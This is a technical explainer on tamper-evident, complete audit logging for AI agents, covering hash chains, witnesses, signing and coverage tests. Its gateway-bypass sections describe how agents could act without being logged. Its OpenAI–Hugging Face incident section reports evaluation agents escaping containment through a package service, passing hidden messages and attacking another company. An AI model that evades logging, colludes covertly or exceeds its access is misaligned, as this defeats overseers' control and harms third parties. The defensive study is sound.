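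To follow a chain by hand, we can use a toy hash that multiplies the previous record's fingerprint by 7, adds the current refund amount, and keeps the last three digits. If record 2's fingerprint is 215 and record 3's refund is 80, then 7 × 215 + 80 = 1585, so record 3's fingerprint is 585.

| Record | Order | Amount | `prev` | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4390 | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| 2 | 4402 | 40 | 25 | 215 |
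| 3 | 4471 | 80 | 215 | 585 |
| 4 | 4475 | 15 | 585 | 110 |
| 5 | 4480 | 60 | 110 | 830 |

Suppose a dishonest employee changes the amount in record 3 from 80 to 8. Its fingerprint becomes 513, but record 4 still contains 585, so anyone who recomputes the chain finds the mismatch. (With the toy hash, the employee could change the amount to 1,080 instead, which also gives 585. SHA-256 makes such coincidences practically impossible to find.)

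If the employee deletes record 5, the remaining four records are still consistent, because no later record contains record 5's fingerprint. Editing record 5 goes unnoticed for the same reason.

The employee can also change record 3 and then recompute everything after it. Record 4 now contains 513 and has the fingerprint 606, record 5 contains 606 and has the fingerprint 302, and the chain is consistent again. This works because computing a hash requires no secret. So a plain hash chain detects careless edits, but not edits by someone who can rewrite the file and knows how the log works.

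### What a witness adds

A witness is an independent party that regularly receives two numbers from the shop, the count of records and the latest fingerprint. Here it holds a count of 5 and a fingerprint of 830.

| What happened | Count | Latest fingerprint | Does the chain reveal it? | Does the witness's copy reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone edited record 3 only | 5 | 830 | Yes, at record 4 | No, both numbers match |
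| Someone cut off record 5 | 4 | 110 | No | Yes |
| Someone edited record 3 and rebuilt the chain | 5 | 302 | No | Yes |
| The agent made a sixth refund that no logger saw | 5 | 830 | No | No |

The witness doesn't need to see any customer data, but it protects only what the shop has already reported. If the shop last reported after record 3, the witness holds 3 and 585, and the employee can still drop or rewrite records 4 and 5. Reporting every minute limits this to the last minute's records.

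No chain can detect the case in the last row, where a refund bypasses the logger. The logger never hashes that refund, so both numbers still match. Signatures and more frequent reports don't change this. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their design goals, and Help Net Security makes the same distinction about halo-record. To find the sixth refund, the shop needs a record from another source, such as the payment service.

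The witness also has to be independent of anyone who might want to change the log. As Help Net Security points out, a witness run by the vendor proves nothing to the vendor's customers. The argument is sound, though Kuan has a commercial interest in it because he plans to fund his work with a hosted witness service. A customer, an outside auditor or a timestamping service could serve as the witness equally well.

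Somebody also has to compare the numbers with the log. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) describes a design that relies on such checks and doesn't trust the logger at all. Earlier work had mostly assumed that a logger was honest until someone broke into it, and tried to protect the records made before the break-in. In Crosby and Wallach's design, the logger must publish a signed fingerprint after each event and prove to auditors, on demand, that a given event is still in the log and that today's log extends yesterday's. If nobody will audit an event, the logger can change it without being caught.

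With a hash chain, such proofs are long because the auditor has to go through every record in between. Crosby and Wallach used a variant of the Merkle tree, which hashes records in pairs, then hashes the resulting fingerprints in pairs, and so on until only one fingerprint, the root, remains. To prove that a record is in the tree, the logger supplies only the neighbouring fingerprints along the path to the root. For a log of 80 million events, the tree cut the proof for one event from about 800 megabytes to 3 kilobytes. Their prototype handled 1,750 events a second on one processor core, far more than the 20 the shop needs.

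### Who holds the signing key

Digital signatures add a secret, which a plain hash chain lacks. The logger signs each record with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. The employee can still recompute the hashes after changing record 3, but can't sign the new records without the private key. If someone removes record 5 from the end of the log, checking the signatures won't detect it, because the first four are still valid.

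| Where the signing key is | Who can still forge records |
|---|---|
| On the agent's machine | An agent with a shell, or anyone who takes over the machine |
| On a gateway that the agent can't log in to | The gateway's administrators, or anyone who takes it over |
| With a separate company that runs the log | That company, or anyone who takes over its systems |

In all three cases, whoever supplies the data can still send something false, and the signature will be valid.

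Sharif's draft is inconsistent about whose key signs the records. Its procedures sign with the agent's private key and verify with the agent's public key, but elsewhere it recommends that an independent component, such as a gateway, write the records and sign them with its own key. A program that followed the verification steps literally would reject records signed this way, even though they are better protected. Hood (2026), another proposal for agent logs, is clearer. The platform that operates the log signs the entries, so an agent can't forge its own audit trail.

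An attacker who takes over the gateway could use even a well-placed key to re-sign old records. Some loggers prevent this by changing the key after every record. They compute the next key from the current state with a function that can't be run backwards, then erase the old key. An attacker who takes over after record 5 finds only the key for record 6 and can't re-sign the earlier records.

### Erasing a record without breaking the chain

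A customer may have a legal right to have personal data deleted, but deleting or blanking a record in a hash chain looks like tampering. Sharif's solution is a tombstone, an entry that replaces the deleted record and contains its original hash. A checker compares this hash with the next record's `prev` and accepts the gap if they match.

A dishonest employee could also replace the refund on order 4471 with a tombstone. The draft keeps the original signature in the tombstone, but that signature covers content that no longer exists, so it can't show who authorised the deletion. The shop should have each tombstone newly signed and report it to the witness. Even then, someone may be able to guess the deleted content from the hash left behind.

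Agent Flight Recorder avoids the gap by chaining only small records that contain a hash of the content. The encrypted content is stored elsewhere, and destroying its key makes it unreadable without changing the chain. Bindschaedler and colleagues compute each record's key from a key for the whole batch, so a deleted record key can be recomputed while the batch key exists. The batch key can likewise be recomputed from a master secret, so the master secret must be destroyed too. A separate random key for each record would be simpler for an organization that expects deletion requests.

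### Agent Flight Recorder in numbers

The prototype is about 1,500 lines of Python. It chains the records, groups every 100 into a Merkle tree with root *M*, and links each batch *t* to the one before:

```
R(t) = H(M(t) followed by R(t−1))
```

It then publishes *R(t)* on a public blockchain, which serves as the witness. Bindschaedler and colleagues added these layers one at a time and measured each version on 10,000 simulated events:

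| Version | Median time per record | Bytes per record | Edits and deletions found | Forks found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain JSON | 20.3 µs | 272 | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed fields in a binary format | 6.0 µs | 476 | 0% | 0% |
| With hash chain | 48.2 µs | 477 | 90% | 0% |
| With Merkle trees | 48.8 µs | 512 | 100% | 0% |
| With blockchain | 47.6 µs | 512 | 100% | 100% |

A fork is a second version of the history that shares its beginning with the first, like the employee's rebuilt chain. Only the outside copy reveals a fork, as in the five-record example. The 90% figure comes from testing changes at ten positions in the log, where the chain missed changes to the last record.

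The full version takes 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per record, about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes more than plain JSON. The abstract presents the totals as what the system adds. Even the totals are tiny compared with a payment request. One record in a hundred takes much longer, around 30 milliseconds, because it closes a batch and the program has to prepare a blockchain transaction.

The 100% result for Merkle trees may not hold in practice. The test log contained exactly 100 full batches, so every record belonged to a finished tree. In a running system, up to 99 of the latest records are not yet in a finished tree. The trees also have to be stored where the attacker can't reach them, or the attacker can rebuild them along with the chain.

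Publishing 100,000 records in batches of 100 would cost an estimated $2.30 on a cheaper secondary network, or $6,885 on Ethereum. At 20 records a second, the shop would fill a batch every 5 seconds and pay about $40 a day on the cheaper network. Batches of 1,000 would cut this to $4 a day but leave up to 50 seconds of records unprotected. Most shops don't need a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues themselves consider a hash chain with write-once storage enough for internal audits, and see the blockchain as useful mainly when two organisations in a dispute never agreed on a witness.

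### Protecting records on a machine under attack

*Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) deals with a harder case, relevant to coding agents with a shell, in which an attacker breaks into a Linux machine and gains full control of it. The log contains the system calls used in the break-in, but the attacker can now change anything in memory or on disk. If the logger waits even briefly before protecting a record, the attacker may alter it first.

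The logging system Nitro uses eBPF to protect each record inside the kernel as it is created. It combines the record, the current secret key and a running tag into a new tag, then immediately replaces the key. An auditor on another machine who knows the starting secret can recompute the final tag and compare it with Nitro's. Nitro also saves the tag from time to time, which helps narrow down where someone changed the log.

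It encrypts these saved tags to prevent a truncation attack that an earlier system allowed. If attackers can read old tags, they can delete the latest records and restore the tag from before those records were added, and the shortened log passes the check.

Zhao and colleagues report that Nitro performed 10 to 25 times better than existing systems in stress tests and 2 to 10 times better on realistic workloads. A variant that filters out redundant events reduced the overhead by a further 34% on average. Nitro also lost almost no records under conditions where the other systems lost 31 to 98%. An overloaded logger that drops most of its records can do more damage than an attacker, even if it protects the rest well.

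These tests involved system calls, not agents' tool calls, so Nitro would supplement a tool-call log. The auditor also shares the starting secret with the machine, so it could forge tags. The scheme works for a company checking its own computers, but a customer who doesn't trust that company would need signatures or an outside witness.

### What laws and standards require

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require the companies that provide or use such systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months. As Bindschaedler and colleagues note, Article 12 doesn't prescribe cryptographic protection against tampering.

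These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, the date Sharif's draft still gives. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. The refund agent is probably not a high-risk system, since the Act's list covers uses such as hiring, education and credit scoring.

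Surapani and colleagues report that NIST's cybersecurity centre has called for logs that resist tampering by agents, but this call is not legally binding on private businesses in the United States. Commercial pressure to keep such logs may come before a legal requirement does. Kuan told Help Net Security that AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, now requires tamper-evident logging and that insurers are starting to ask about it.

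The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's standards, has not agreed on a technical standard for agent logs. Sharif's text is an individual draft, which anyone can submit, and the IETF's page for the March version lists no IETF group behind it. The "Standards Track" label on the August version indicates only the author's intention, and the draft expires on 19 February 2027 unless a new version replaces it. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), a competing proposal updated in September, is also an individual draft. A vendor that advertises compliance with an "IETF standard" for agent audit trails is referring to a proposal that can still change or lapse.

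## Actions that do not pass through the interception point

A hash chain with a witness can show that nobody changed the shop's five recorded refunds, but it can't reveal a sixth refund that bypassed the logger. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge this limit in AEGIS, which intercepts calls in a patched client library. They exclude "direct tool or API calls issued outside the instrumented client" from the attacks it defends against.

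A support agent with three fixed tools has no obvious way to make calls that bypass the gateway. But if the shop also gives it a shell to analyse spreadsheets of orders, the agent can run programs, and a program may be able to reach the payment service directly.

### Another network route

The shop blocks the agent's machine from the internet and lets it reach only the gateway and an internal package service, which downloads software libraries on request and keeps copies. The package service needs internet access, so if an agent can make the service fetch or send something other than a package, the agent's machine has an indirect route to the internet, even though its network rules still look strict.

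For a refund sent this way, a hook in the harness would log a shell command, the package service would log an odd download, and the gateway would log nothing. The shop can close this route by filling the package service with approved libraries in advance and disconnecting it from the internet. If the service has to stay online, the shop can restrict which addresses it contacts and log every request it makes, but some requests could still bypass the gateway.

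### A credential that also works without the gateway

If the payment key was in the harness's settings before the shop installed its gateway, any leftover copy still works, and someone who finds it can issue refunds directly. The gateway doesn't log these refunds, and the payment service logs them under the same key as all the others, so they look ordinary until someone compares the two logs.

To close this gap, the shop should create a new key, store it only in the gateway and revoke the old one. Blocking the agent's network access isn't enough, because a copied key also works from other machines. Some services accept a key only from listed addresses, which makes a stolen copy much less useful.

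However, the shop can revoke only its own keys. In the OpenAI incident described below, agents used strangers' credentials that they had found on the public internet.

### One recorded call with many effects

Suppose the agent runs a script that refunds 80 dollars on each of 40 orders. The wrapper records one tool call and one result, perhaps just "done", for 3,200 dollars in refunds. The log's coverage is complete when measured in tool calls, even though it records none of the 40 refunds individually.

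Storing the script's text helps a reader see what it was supposed to do. But the text doesn't show which of the 40 requests succeeded, and the script may have downloaded and run a second script that isn't in the log. It is better to record each effect where it happens. If the script has no payment key and must send its refunds through the gateway, the gateway writes 40 entries. When a payment API accepts a list of refunds in a single request, the gateway should also write one entry per order.

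### Other agents and scheduled jobs

A script that the agent schedules for later, like the cron job described earlier, runs in a process that is not linked to any conversation. An agent can also cause a later action through another agent. Suppose the support agent writes "refund approved" in the notes on order 4471, and an accounts agent reads the note that night and issues the refund. Both agents' logs are accurate, but nothing connects the refund to the conversation that caused it.

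Credentials that expire at the end of a run stop the leftover script but not the accounts agent, which has valid credentials of its own. In the accounts agent's case, the note should carry the identifier of the tool call that wrote it, and the agent's gateway should copy that identifier into the refund record.

The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, advises companies to monitor the whole sequence of an agent's tool calls, because installing a package, looking up a credential and sending an external request each look ordinary alone. If three agents each take one of those steps, no single agent's sequence looks suspicious, so the monitor has to combine their logs to detect the pattern.

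### Tools that run on the model provider's servers

When a tool runs on the provider's machines, the organization using the agent can't observe its work with proxies or kernel sensors. The organization can log only what the provider reports, so it can't record for itself which addresses the tool contacted or how often it retried.

The shop can switch off the provider's tools and offer its own versions through the gateway. If it needs the provider's versions, it should export whatever log the provider offers. It should also keep credentials out of the conversation, because code on the provider's servers can't issue a refund without a payment key.

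### A compromised logger

Someone who takes over the gateway can pay refunds without recording them, or record an 80-dollar refund as 8 dollars with a valid signature. Hash chains and witnesses protect only the entries made before the takeover.

Narrowing this gap requires a record from a source that shares no machine, administrator or credential with the gateway, such as the payment service's own log. A kernel sensor on the gateway's machine won't help if the attacker has administrator rights there.

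### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

Several of these gaps occurred together in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. Each run had its own isolated container with no direct internet access. Many tasks required installing software, so OpenAI let the agents use an internal package service. According to OpenAI's report, this service became the agents' main route to the internet, and they also used it to exchange messages.

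The route to the internet depended on flaws in the service's software, but the agents could exchange messages without them. OpenAI had given many workloads the same credential for the service, and the agents used it to leave notes for each other. A service that identifies its users by credential can't distinguish between workloads that share one.

OpenAI invited two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents that sent over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

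The company had several warnings before the attack:

- **Around 26 May:** An internal team saw an agent using a message board in the package service, along with cases of forbidden internet access.
- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raised an alert about a port sweep, a search for open network services. Responders traced it to the evaluation and found that the agents were using the package service as a message board and as a way into the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.
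- **5 July:** The package service had failed under the agents' activity, and another alert followed. Responders found that the agents had gained administrator access. They took the service offline, rebuilt it and removed the shared credential from new workloads.
- **7 July:** The cyber evaluations resumed.

Agents reached the internet again on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI stopped the evaluation only on 19 July, after an alert about unusual activity by the package service's accounts.

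Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports on the early warnings. On 27 June the monitoring raised an alert and the responders explained it correctly, but they let the run continue. A port sweep is probably easy to dismiss when the workload is a hacking test. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the message board or understand its significance.

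OpenAI also says that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That might not have been enough, given what happened to the earlier alerts. A new rule addresses this weakness more directly by expecting the teams on call to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

### What the investigators could reconstruct

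| Record | What it contained | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts of about 1,300 agent runs, held by OpenAI | The agents' reasoning and tool calls | Exact times of individual actions, and parts of many runs |
| The package service's stored files, held by OpenAI | Over 70,000 messages and files | Messages that agents exchanged elsewhere |
| The agents' logs on an outside machine, partly retrieved by Hugging Face | Commands the agents ran from there | Whatever Hugging Face couldn't retrieve or decrypt |
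| Hugging Face's platform logs | Activity on its own servers | The model and company behind the activity |

METR estimates that its transcripts contain a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board in the week of the attack. Some transcripts lost pieces when containers were reset, and others appeared to end early. As far as METR could find, the spoofed tool calls mentioned earlier, which displayed one command while running another, were all small, obvious tests. They still show that a log of requested commands doesn't prove which commands ran.

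OpenAI copied the message archive on 20 July, a day after agents gained administrator access to the systems that held it. METR considers it unlikely that agents had materially altered the archive but can't rule it out.

According to Hugging Face's technical timeline, the company retrieved only part of the agents' logs in its investigation of the incident. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company as saying that "we were able to retrieve some of the agent logs" from the machine the agents had used as their base. The company matched these with its platform logs and reconstructed about 17,600 actions.

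Hugging Face's first statement, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an analysis of "the full attacker action log" with more than 17,000 events. This seems to contradict the company's later statement, unless "full" meant everything it had recovered by then. The 17,600 actions are a minimum, and Hugging Face gives no estimate of how many it missed. The limit didn't apply to OpenAI, which had transcripts from its own systems.

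Hugging Face and METR drew different conclusions about the agents' motive because they worked from different records. Hugging Face relied mainly on logs of actions and inferred that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. METR could read the agents' reasoning and concluded that they mainly wanted to find out how the automated scorer worked.

None of Hugging Face's records identified the attacker. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. The link between OpenAI's agents and the intrusion emerged only on 20 July, when OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack.

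### Forcing calls through the gateway

Five measures would make it harder for an agent to act without leaving a record. The first is to deny outgoing traffic by default, so that the agent's machine can connect only to destinations on a list. For the support agent, that list could contain only the gateway. Whoever draws up the list should also check what each permitted service can reach.

The gateway should hold the credentials for the real services, and each run should have its own identity. These two measures work well together. At the start of a conversation, the harness obtains a short-lived token that is valid only at the gateway:

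```
# when the run starts
token = issue_token(run_id = "run_5d1c",
                    tools = ["find_order", "issue_refund"],
                    valid_for = "15 minutes")

# in the gateway, for each call
function handle(call, token):
    run = verify(token)            # refuses unknown or expired tokens
    if call.tool not in run.tools: refuse
    store(intent, run.run_id, call)
    result = execute(call, service_key_for(call.tool))
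    store(outcome, run.run_id, call.id, result)
    return result
```

The payment service doesn't accept the token, so an agent that copies it can use it only through the gateway, which logs the call. Another agent could still use the token, and its refunds would then be logged under `run_5d1c`. The gateway can limit this by accepting each token only from the machine that runs the token's conversation.

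Removing a shared credential isn't enough to give each run its own identity. OpenAI removed the credential from new workloads on 5 and 6 July, but by 8 July the agents had a new message board in the same service. Separate identities would have let the service log which run wrote each message. Adding separate storage areas would have stopped the runs from reading each other's notes there.

The workload must also be unable to change the network limits, because a firewall rule offers little protection if a compromised service has permission to rewrite it. On 19 July, agents used stolen credentials to create new public entry points in OpenAI's cloud network, which may have exposed some internal systems to the internet.

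Independent sensors on the host and the platform can reveal calls that avoided the gateway, though they don't force any calls through it. The sensors' credentials need separate storage too. The 956 secrets that agents read on 19 July included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI doesn't report that the agents used them.

| Measure | What OpenAI says it has done |
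|---|---|
| Outgoing traffic denied by default | Denied all of it at first in the affected environment, and is now restricting it to approved destinations. High-risk workloads may use only a cached form of internet access, for specific purposes |
| Service credentials held only by the gateway | Not among the listed changes, though OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads |
| Separate identity for each run | Not among the listed changes |
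| Network limits the workload can't alter | Uses gateways and independent firewalls, with controls meant to stop workloads from changing their own limits |
| Independent host and platform sensors | Is adding host sensors and a common standard for monitoring identities, networks and administrative systems |

A measure that isn't listed may still be in use. OpenAI also removed the package service from this environment and now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines, which isolate it better from the host. These are the company's own statements, and several describe unfinished work. METR's investigation did not cover the planned fixes.

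### What the restrictions cost

When OpenAI announced its first restrictions in July, it said they came "at the cost of research velocity". The package service had been there because many tasks are impossible without extra software. A support agent that only looks up orders, refunds them and writes to customers loses almost nothing under a default ban on outgoing traffic. If it also analyses spreadsheets, someone has to install the libraries in advance and approve new ones. A coding agent may need new packages every day, and each service that supplies them could become another route out.

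Giving each conversation its own identity requires automation. If the shop has 200 conversations at any moment and each lasts ten minutes, it has to issue 1,200 tokens an hour. No conversation can start while the program that issues the tokens is down. The gateway also becomes a more attractive target, because it now holds every service key.

Restrictions can encourage the behaviour they are meant to prevent. In May, an OpenAI agent had to complete a spreadsheet using linked files, but it couldn't download them without internet access, so it tried to get online through the package service. In the July evaluation, 198 of the 898 tasks (about 22%) had never been solved by any model, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

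Most of this activity came from a model that had been trained to be persistent and ran without the usual safeguards, so a support agent would probably give up sooner. It still makes sense to give the agent a legitimate next step, such as passing a refused refund to a person.

### Can a list of routes ever be complete?

One objection to this approach is that nobody can list every route. The six classes above may be incomplete, and each contains flaws that no one has found yet. The OpenAI incident supports this objection. Responders blocked the paths they knew about and brought the rebuilt package service online early on 6 July. Less than 47 hours later, agents were back on the internet through a previously unknown flaw.

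Denying traffic by default partly answers this, because the shop then has to list only the routes it permits, and that list can be short and checked by a person. But each permitted service is a large program with unknown flaws, so it is better to permit a few simple services than many complex ones. Anderson wanted a reference monitor to be small for much the same reason.

Overlapping controls also help, as long as they fail independently. If a network filter and a sensor each miss one forbidden connection in ten, and their failures are independent, together they miss one in a hundred. But the second control adds nothing against an attacker with a stolen administrator password that disables both.

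The shop can find refunds that bypassed the middleware in the payment service's log, because every refund goes through that service. This doesn't work for a stolen customer list, because a copy can end up on any server, and the shop has no access to that server's log.

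## Testing whether the log is complete

If the shop can count the refunds that bypassed its gateway, it can also calculate its log's coverage, which *Auditable Agents* measures as an action coverage rate:

```
action coverage rate = relevant actions with at least one recorded field
                       / all relevant actions
```

The shop decides which actions are relevant, ideally before anyone looks at the log. An action counts as recorded even if its entry has low fidelity, such as one that contains only the words "tool called". If no relevant action took place, the rate is 1 by convention.

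The share of actions that were logged is hard to measure because the denominator includes actions nobody recorded. If the gateway logged 985 refunds and the shop takes its total from the same log, it gets 985/985 = 100%, however many refunds bypassed the gateway.

The completeness of a log can't be established from the log alone. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* proves this by comparing two versions of the same month. In the first, the agent issues 985 refunds and the gateway logs them all. In the second, the agent issues the same 985 refunds plus one that bypasses the gateway. The log is identical in both versions, so any rule that reads only the log has to give the same verdict on both. That verdict has to be "undecidable", because "complete" would be wrong in the second version and "incomplete" would be wrong in the first.

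The total number of calls made therefore has to come from outside the log. The shop can get it from someone else's records, or make the calls itself and count them.

### Reconciliation with a second log

Reconciliation means matching two independently kept logs entry by entry. Suppose the payment service lists 1,000 calls under the agent's credentials in September, and the gateway's log has a matching entry for 985 of them. The gateway's coverage for that service is 98.5%, and the other 15 calls need explaining.

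```
service = payment service's export, agent's key, September
gateway = gateway log, 31 August to 1 October

for each s in service:
    g = entry in gateway with g.call_id == s.reference
    if there is none:               report s as missing from the gateway log
    else if the amounts differ:     report both
for each g in gateway dated September:
    if no s in service matches it:  report g as missing from the service
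```

The gateway's period is a day longer at each end because a refund near midnight may fall in different months on the two clocks. The matching relies on the call identifier in the service's reference field.

Some of the 15 calls may have ordinary explanations, such as a gateway crash that lost records still in memory, or a staff member borrowing the agent's key. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* describes a similar hypothetical case, in which a mail gateway shows four emails from an agent's account but the agent's own log has three, even though that log is signed and its hash chain verifies. The agent may have sent the fourth email by an unlogged path, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. Telling which happened requires another record that shows who sent the email, such as the mail gateway's identifier for the sending program. A key held only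 by the agent's gateway would rule out the third explanation in advance.

The pattern of the missing calls is more informative than their number. Fifteen missing refunds made within the same five seconds suggest a crash, but if they were made on different nights and all went to the same card, that suggests someone has found a way around the gateway.

The second loop looks for gateway entries with no match in the service's export. Financial auditors likewise check separately for completeness, meaning that the books contain every event, and occurrence, meaning that the events in the books happened. An unmatched gateway entry may be an intent record for a request that never arrived, a refund that the service refused and didn't list, or a false entry. None of these lowers the gateway's coverage. But if the service's export is itself incomplete, coverage must be recalculated because the true denominator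 is larger than 1,000.

*Hearsay* measured how well this kind of comparison works. The researchers ran coding agents in a sandbox that logged the messages between the harness and the model in a ledger the harness did not control. They then removed, changed or added one item in copies of the harnesses' records and had a program compare each record with the ledger in both directions. On one set of runs, for which they had fixed every rule in advance, the program flagged 64 of 66 altered records and none of 84 unaltered ones. On another set, it flagged 109 of 115 altered records.

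Readers who had only the record did much worse on a similar set. The best model flagged 49% of altered records as altered, and 5% of clean ones. Majority votes among three human annotators flagged 37% and 10%. In another test, the team made a harness write falsehoods in 28 runs. The harness's own hash chain passed verification every time, but the outside ledger revealed the falsehoods in all 28 runs.

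The ledger also revealed a gap that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts one tool call per turn. If the model sends several at once, the harness refuses the reply and saves neither the reply nor the refusal. In 19 of 28 runs, its records were missing replies refused for this reason or one other. The harness never ran the calls in those replies, so a receiving service would have no record of them either. A second log can only reveal actions that pass through the point where it is placed, so recording what an agent attempted requires a log between the model and the harness.

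The export also misses calls made with unknown credentials, because the shop asked only for calls under the agent's key. If the agent found and used the finance team's key to issue a refund, that refund isn't among the 1,000. The shop can catch this by exporting every refund on its account, whatever the key, and tracing each to an owner. If the account shows 1,340 refunds, of which 1,000 belong to the agent and 330 to staff, ten are unexplained. But a call an agent makes with a stranger's credentials, as in the OpenAI incident, won't appear in any export the shop can get. The 98.5% is therefore an upper limit, and each newly discovered call lowers it.

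### Seeded calls

Many actions have no second log to compare with the middleware's. For example, the agent may read a customer's file in a database that has no audit log. In such cases, a tester can make a known number of calls, look for each one in the middleware's log, and calculate the fraction that was recorded.

Suppose a tester makes 300 calls and finds all of them. To see what this shows, let *p* be the share of calls that the logger misses, and assume that each miss is independent of the others. The logger records any one call with probability 1 − *p*, and all 300 with probability (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. If *p* is 1%, that is 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049, so a logger this bad would pass the test less than 5% of the time. The exact limit is the *p* at which the chance of passing is 5%:

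```
(1 − p)^300 = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099
```

If 300 calls are made and all appear in the log, the miss rate is below about 1% at 95% confidence. For other numbers of calls with no misses, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of calls.

| Miss rate to rule out at 95% confidence | Calls needed, with none missed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

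Even with no misses among the 300, the miss rate could be just under 1%. At that rate, nearly 10 of the agent's 1,000 monthly refunds could go unlogged, worth up to 800 dollars in total. A single miss raises the upper limit on the miss rate to about 1.6%.

The bound holds only for the routes tested. Three hundred refunds sent through the gateway don't test whether the log captures refunds sent from a shell. If the tester splits the calls evenly over three routes, each route gets 100 calls and a bound of about 3%. The tester should also try routes that are supposed to be closed, such as a direct request with the old payment key, and expect each attempt to be either refused or logged.

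Independence is the weaker assumption, because loggers tend to lose records in bunches, during a crash or an overload. A test of 300 calls on a quiet morning could miss every such period. It is better to spread the calls over several days, including busy hours, and to include some that fail or time out. The logger shouldn't be able to recognise the test calls, so the tester leaves them unmarked and keeps the list of them outside the logger.

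Some of the test calls should come from the agent, because a script may take a slightly different path through the harness. But an agent sometimes doesn't make the call it was asked to make, so before counting a missing entry as a logging failure, the tester has to confirm from the payment service or the changed data that the call took place.

### Breaking the logger on purpose

Fault tests check whether the agent can keep acting when the logger fails, whereas seeded calls normally test the logger while it is working. The tester sends a steady stream of numbered calls, causes a fault, and afterwards compares the lists of calls sent, calls carried out and calls logged. Any call that was carried out but not logged is an unrecorded action.

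To introduce the first fault, the tester should kill the logging process abruptly, because an ordinary shutdown may give it time to write queued entries that a crash would lose. If the logger is part of the gateway, killing it also stops the refunds, so the tester should check whether the harness falls back to another route.

The second test is to fill the logger's queue by sending order lookups faster than the storage accepts their records, then issue a refund and check whether the log contains the refund's record.

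The third test is to cut the logger off from its storage. The storage can return an error, or the network can drop requests without replying so that they hang. Code that handles the error properly may still wait forever on a hung request, or give up and let the action through.

Suppose the tester requests 300 refunds, one per second, and cuts off the storage during the middle 100:

| What the gateway does without its storage | Refunds paid | In the log after recovery | Unrecorded |
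|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses refunds | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| Writes to a local file and sends it later | 300 | 300 | 0 |
| Keeps records in a memory queue | 300 | 300 | 0 |
| Discards records | 300 | 200 | 100 |

The third row looks as good as the second only because the test neither overflowed the queue nor killed the gateway. At two records per refund, the test added 200 records in 100 seconds to a queue that may hold 2,048. The tester has to continue until the queue overflows and, in another run, kill the gateway while the storage is still down.

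The shop should start with a staging copy and the payment provider's test mode, so that the test doesn't issue 300 real refunds. But staging often has different settings from production, and these may include the setting for whether to refuse calls or let them continue during a fault. The shop should therefore repeat at least one fault in production at a quiet hour.

### Telling a quiet agent from a silent logger

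The tests so far happen on particular days. Between them, the log itself should make losses visible. Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026), in *HANSARD*, propose an architecture for investigating groups of agents in which each monitored channel numbers its entries consecutively. A lost entry then leaves a gap:

```
seq 8841  14:03:07  issue_refund  order 4471
seq 8842  14:03:09  find_order    order 4475
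seq 8844  14:03:15  find_order    order 4480
```

If the gateway numbers log entries consecutively and entry 8843 is missing, a program can raise an alarm as soon as 8844 arrives. The gateway has to assign the number before the entry enters the queue. If the storage assigns it on arrival, an entry that the queue dropped never gets a number, so the sequence has no gap. The counter also has to continue across restarts, or each restart has to open a new, labelled sequence.

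Sequence numbers don't help with calls that never reach the channel. They also don't stop a dishonest logger from leaving out a refund and numbering the remaining entries without a gap. Sardianos and colleagues accept that no design can defeat such a logger from within one organisation's systems, and rely on inconsistencies between its log and records that other parties hold.

The last entries are a problem too. If the logger stops after 8844, no later number arrives to reveal a gap, and the log looks just as it would if no customer had written. Regular heartbeat entries solve this. Once a minute, say, the logger writes an entry whether or not anything has happened:

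```
02:00  heartbeat  last_seq 9120  dropped 0
02:01  heartbeat  last_seq 9120  dropped 0
02:04  heartbeat  last_seq 9163  dropped 0
```

The agent made no API calls between 02:00 and 02:01, because the heartbeat arrived and its record number hadn't changed. At 02:02 and 02:03, nothing arrived from the logger. The next heartbeat shows that the gateway numbered 43 records in the meantime, so the shop can check whether entries 9121 to 9163 arrived late or not at all.

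One heartbeat a minute adds 1,440 entries a day to the shop's 1,728,000. Heartbeats have to pass through the same queue and storage as ordinary records, since a separate heartbeat program could keep running while the queue is stuck. The alarm for missing heartbeats should run on another machine. Even then, a heartbeat shows only that the logger is running. If a configuration change sends the agent's calls around the gateway, the heartbeats continue and the agent appears inactive. A seeded call through the agent's real path every few minutes would reveal the change.

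### When every tool call is there and the log still isn't enough

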